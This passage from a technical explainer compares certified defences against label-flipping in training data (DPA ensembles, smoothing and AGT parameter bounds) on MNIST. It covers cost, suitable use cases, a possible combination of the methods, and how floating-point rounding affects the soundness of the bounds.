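DPA, smoothing and AGT can all handle label flips, so Sosnin and colleagues compared them on the ten-class MNIST digits. AGT used the compressed images and the short training run described earlier. DPA had higher certified accuracy at every number of flipped labels. AGT did better than smoothing only when few labels could be wrong.

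Training DPA's 3,000 models at 0.4 minutes each takes about 20 hours, roughly 15,000 times as long as the few seconds reported for AGT. Storing the ensemble takes 3,000 times the memory of one such model, and each prediction requires running all of them. The models are independent, though, so 20 machines could train them in about an hour.

This test doesn't isolate the quality of the certificates. Sosnin and colleagues copied the curves for DPA and smoothing from the original papers instead of rerunning the methods. Each model in the DPA ensemble was also larger than the AGT model and trained with fewer restrictions. AGT may have lost accuracy both because its model had to be small enough to certify and because its bounds were loose. Whatever the cause, DPA is clearly better on this dataset for a user who wants the most accurate classifier with a guarantee against label flips.

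The ten classes also put AGT at a disadvantage, because its bounds are especially loose for cross-entropy with many classes.

### Choosing between them

DPA makes sense when the training set is large, the possible errors affect a limited number of examples and the user is free to replace the model with an ensemble. A large set of images of the same kind of object, collected from mostly reliable sources, would be a suitable case. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that ensembles like DPA scale to larger models than their own method does.

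Parameter bounds make more sense when the user needs a guarantee about an existing training procedure. A hospital that has validated one model can't use a DPA certificate for it, because that certificate applies to the ensemble's predictions. Bounds also suit data with small measurement errors in every record, and datasets too small to divide. Splitting 714 survey respondents among 100 models, for example, would give each model only about seven people.

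Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future work, but don't test this. One could train each model of a DPA ensemble with AGT and certify how many wrong labels its training data can contain without changing its vote.

Suppose 50 models vote between two classes and split 40 to 10. With DPA alone, 15 wrong labels in 15 different parts could produce a tie. If AGT proves that each of the 40 majority votes is stable under four wrong labels in its part, an attacker needs at least five wrong labels to switch one vote. A tie then takes at least $15 \times 5 = 75$ wrong labels.

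Dividing the data makes the batches smaller, so each wrong label has more influence on the average gradient and the bounds widen faster. With 3,000 parts of 20 images, AGT could probably certify nothing. With 10 or 20 large parts it might, but the ensemble would then have fewer votes, so changing only a few could change its prediction. Only experiments can show whether any number of parts gives a better result than DPA alone.

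### Proofs with real numbers, programs with rounding

The soundness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but the programs usually compute in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. The next single-precision number above 1 is about 1.00000012. If the exact upper bound for a parameter is 1.00000003, the program rounds it to 1. A reachable parameter value of 1.00000002 then lies outside the computed bounds, and every later step starts from an interval that is slightly too narrow.

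Lorenz and colleagues defend their view that rounding errors are negligible by noting that earlier tools for certifying trained networks have the same limitation, but this doesn't show that the errors are harmless. A better argument is that one rounding error is at most about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ of the result, while even FullCert's radius for the digits is $10^{-4}$. The bounds are also usually much wider than the reachable set, which leaves room for small errors.

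However, rounding errors add up. The first layer of a digit classifier sums 784 products for each neuron. In the worst case, the relative error of such a sum is about

$$784 \times 6 \times 10^{-8} \approx 4.7 \times 10^{-5}$$

which is nearly half of FullCert's radius. Most errors cancel, so the typical error is more like $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A false guarantee is therefore unlikely for a prediction with a clear margin, but a deterministic guarantee shouldn't depend on typical behaviour.

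An easy check is to repeat the run in double precision, where rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller. If the bounds barely move and the same predictions pass the test, that is good evidence, though not proof, that rounding had no effect.

Outward rounding keeps the bounds sound despite rounding error. After every operation, the program rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up to the next number it can represent. The upper bound in the example becomes 1.00000012 instead of 1, so the interval still contains the parameter. Each computed interval then contains the exact one, so the proof by induction over the training steps applies to the program itself.

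Processors support rounding in a chosen direction, but the matrix routines that PyTorch uses round to the nearest number. Rump designed his method for matrix products with directed rounding in mind. It computes the product of the centres twice, once rounded down and once rounded up, which brings the total from three matrix products to four. Another option is to keep the standard routines and widen each result by the largest possible rounding error. For a sum of $k$ products $a_i b_i$, that error is approximately

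$$k \times 6 \times 10^{-8} \times \sum_{i=1}^{k} |a_i b_i|$$

Similar techniques exist for trained networks. Sosnin and colleagues mention that Singh and colleagues used linear bounds with interval coefficients in 2019 so that certification would be sound under floating-point arithmetic.

Ordinary training also rounds its results, so the deployed model differs slightly from the one that exact arithmetic would produce. Outward rounding covers this difference if the training run and the bound computation perform the same operations in the same order. If the exact result of an operation lies between two representable bounds, rounding it to the nearest representable number can't move it outside them. But graphics processors may add the terms of a sum in different orders on different runs, which can change the last digits. Widening the bounds by the largest possible rounding error covers every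 order.

DPA's certificates avoid most of these problems because they only count votes, which are whole numbers. But retraining on an unchanged part of the training data must still give a model with the same vote, so the order of operations has to be fixed there too.
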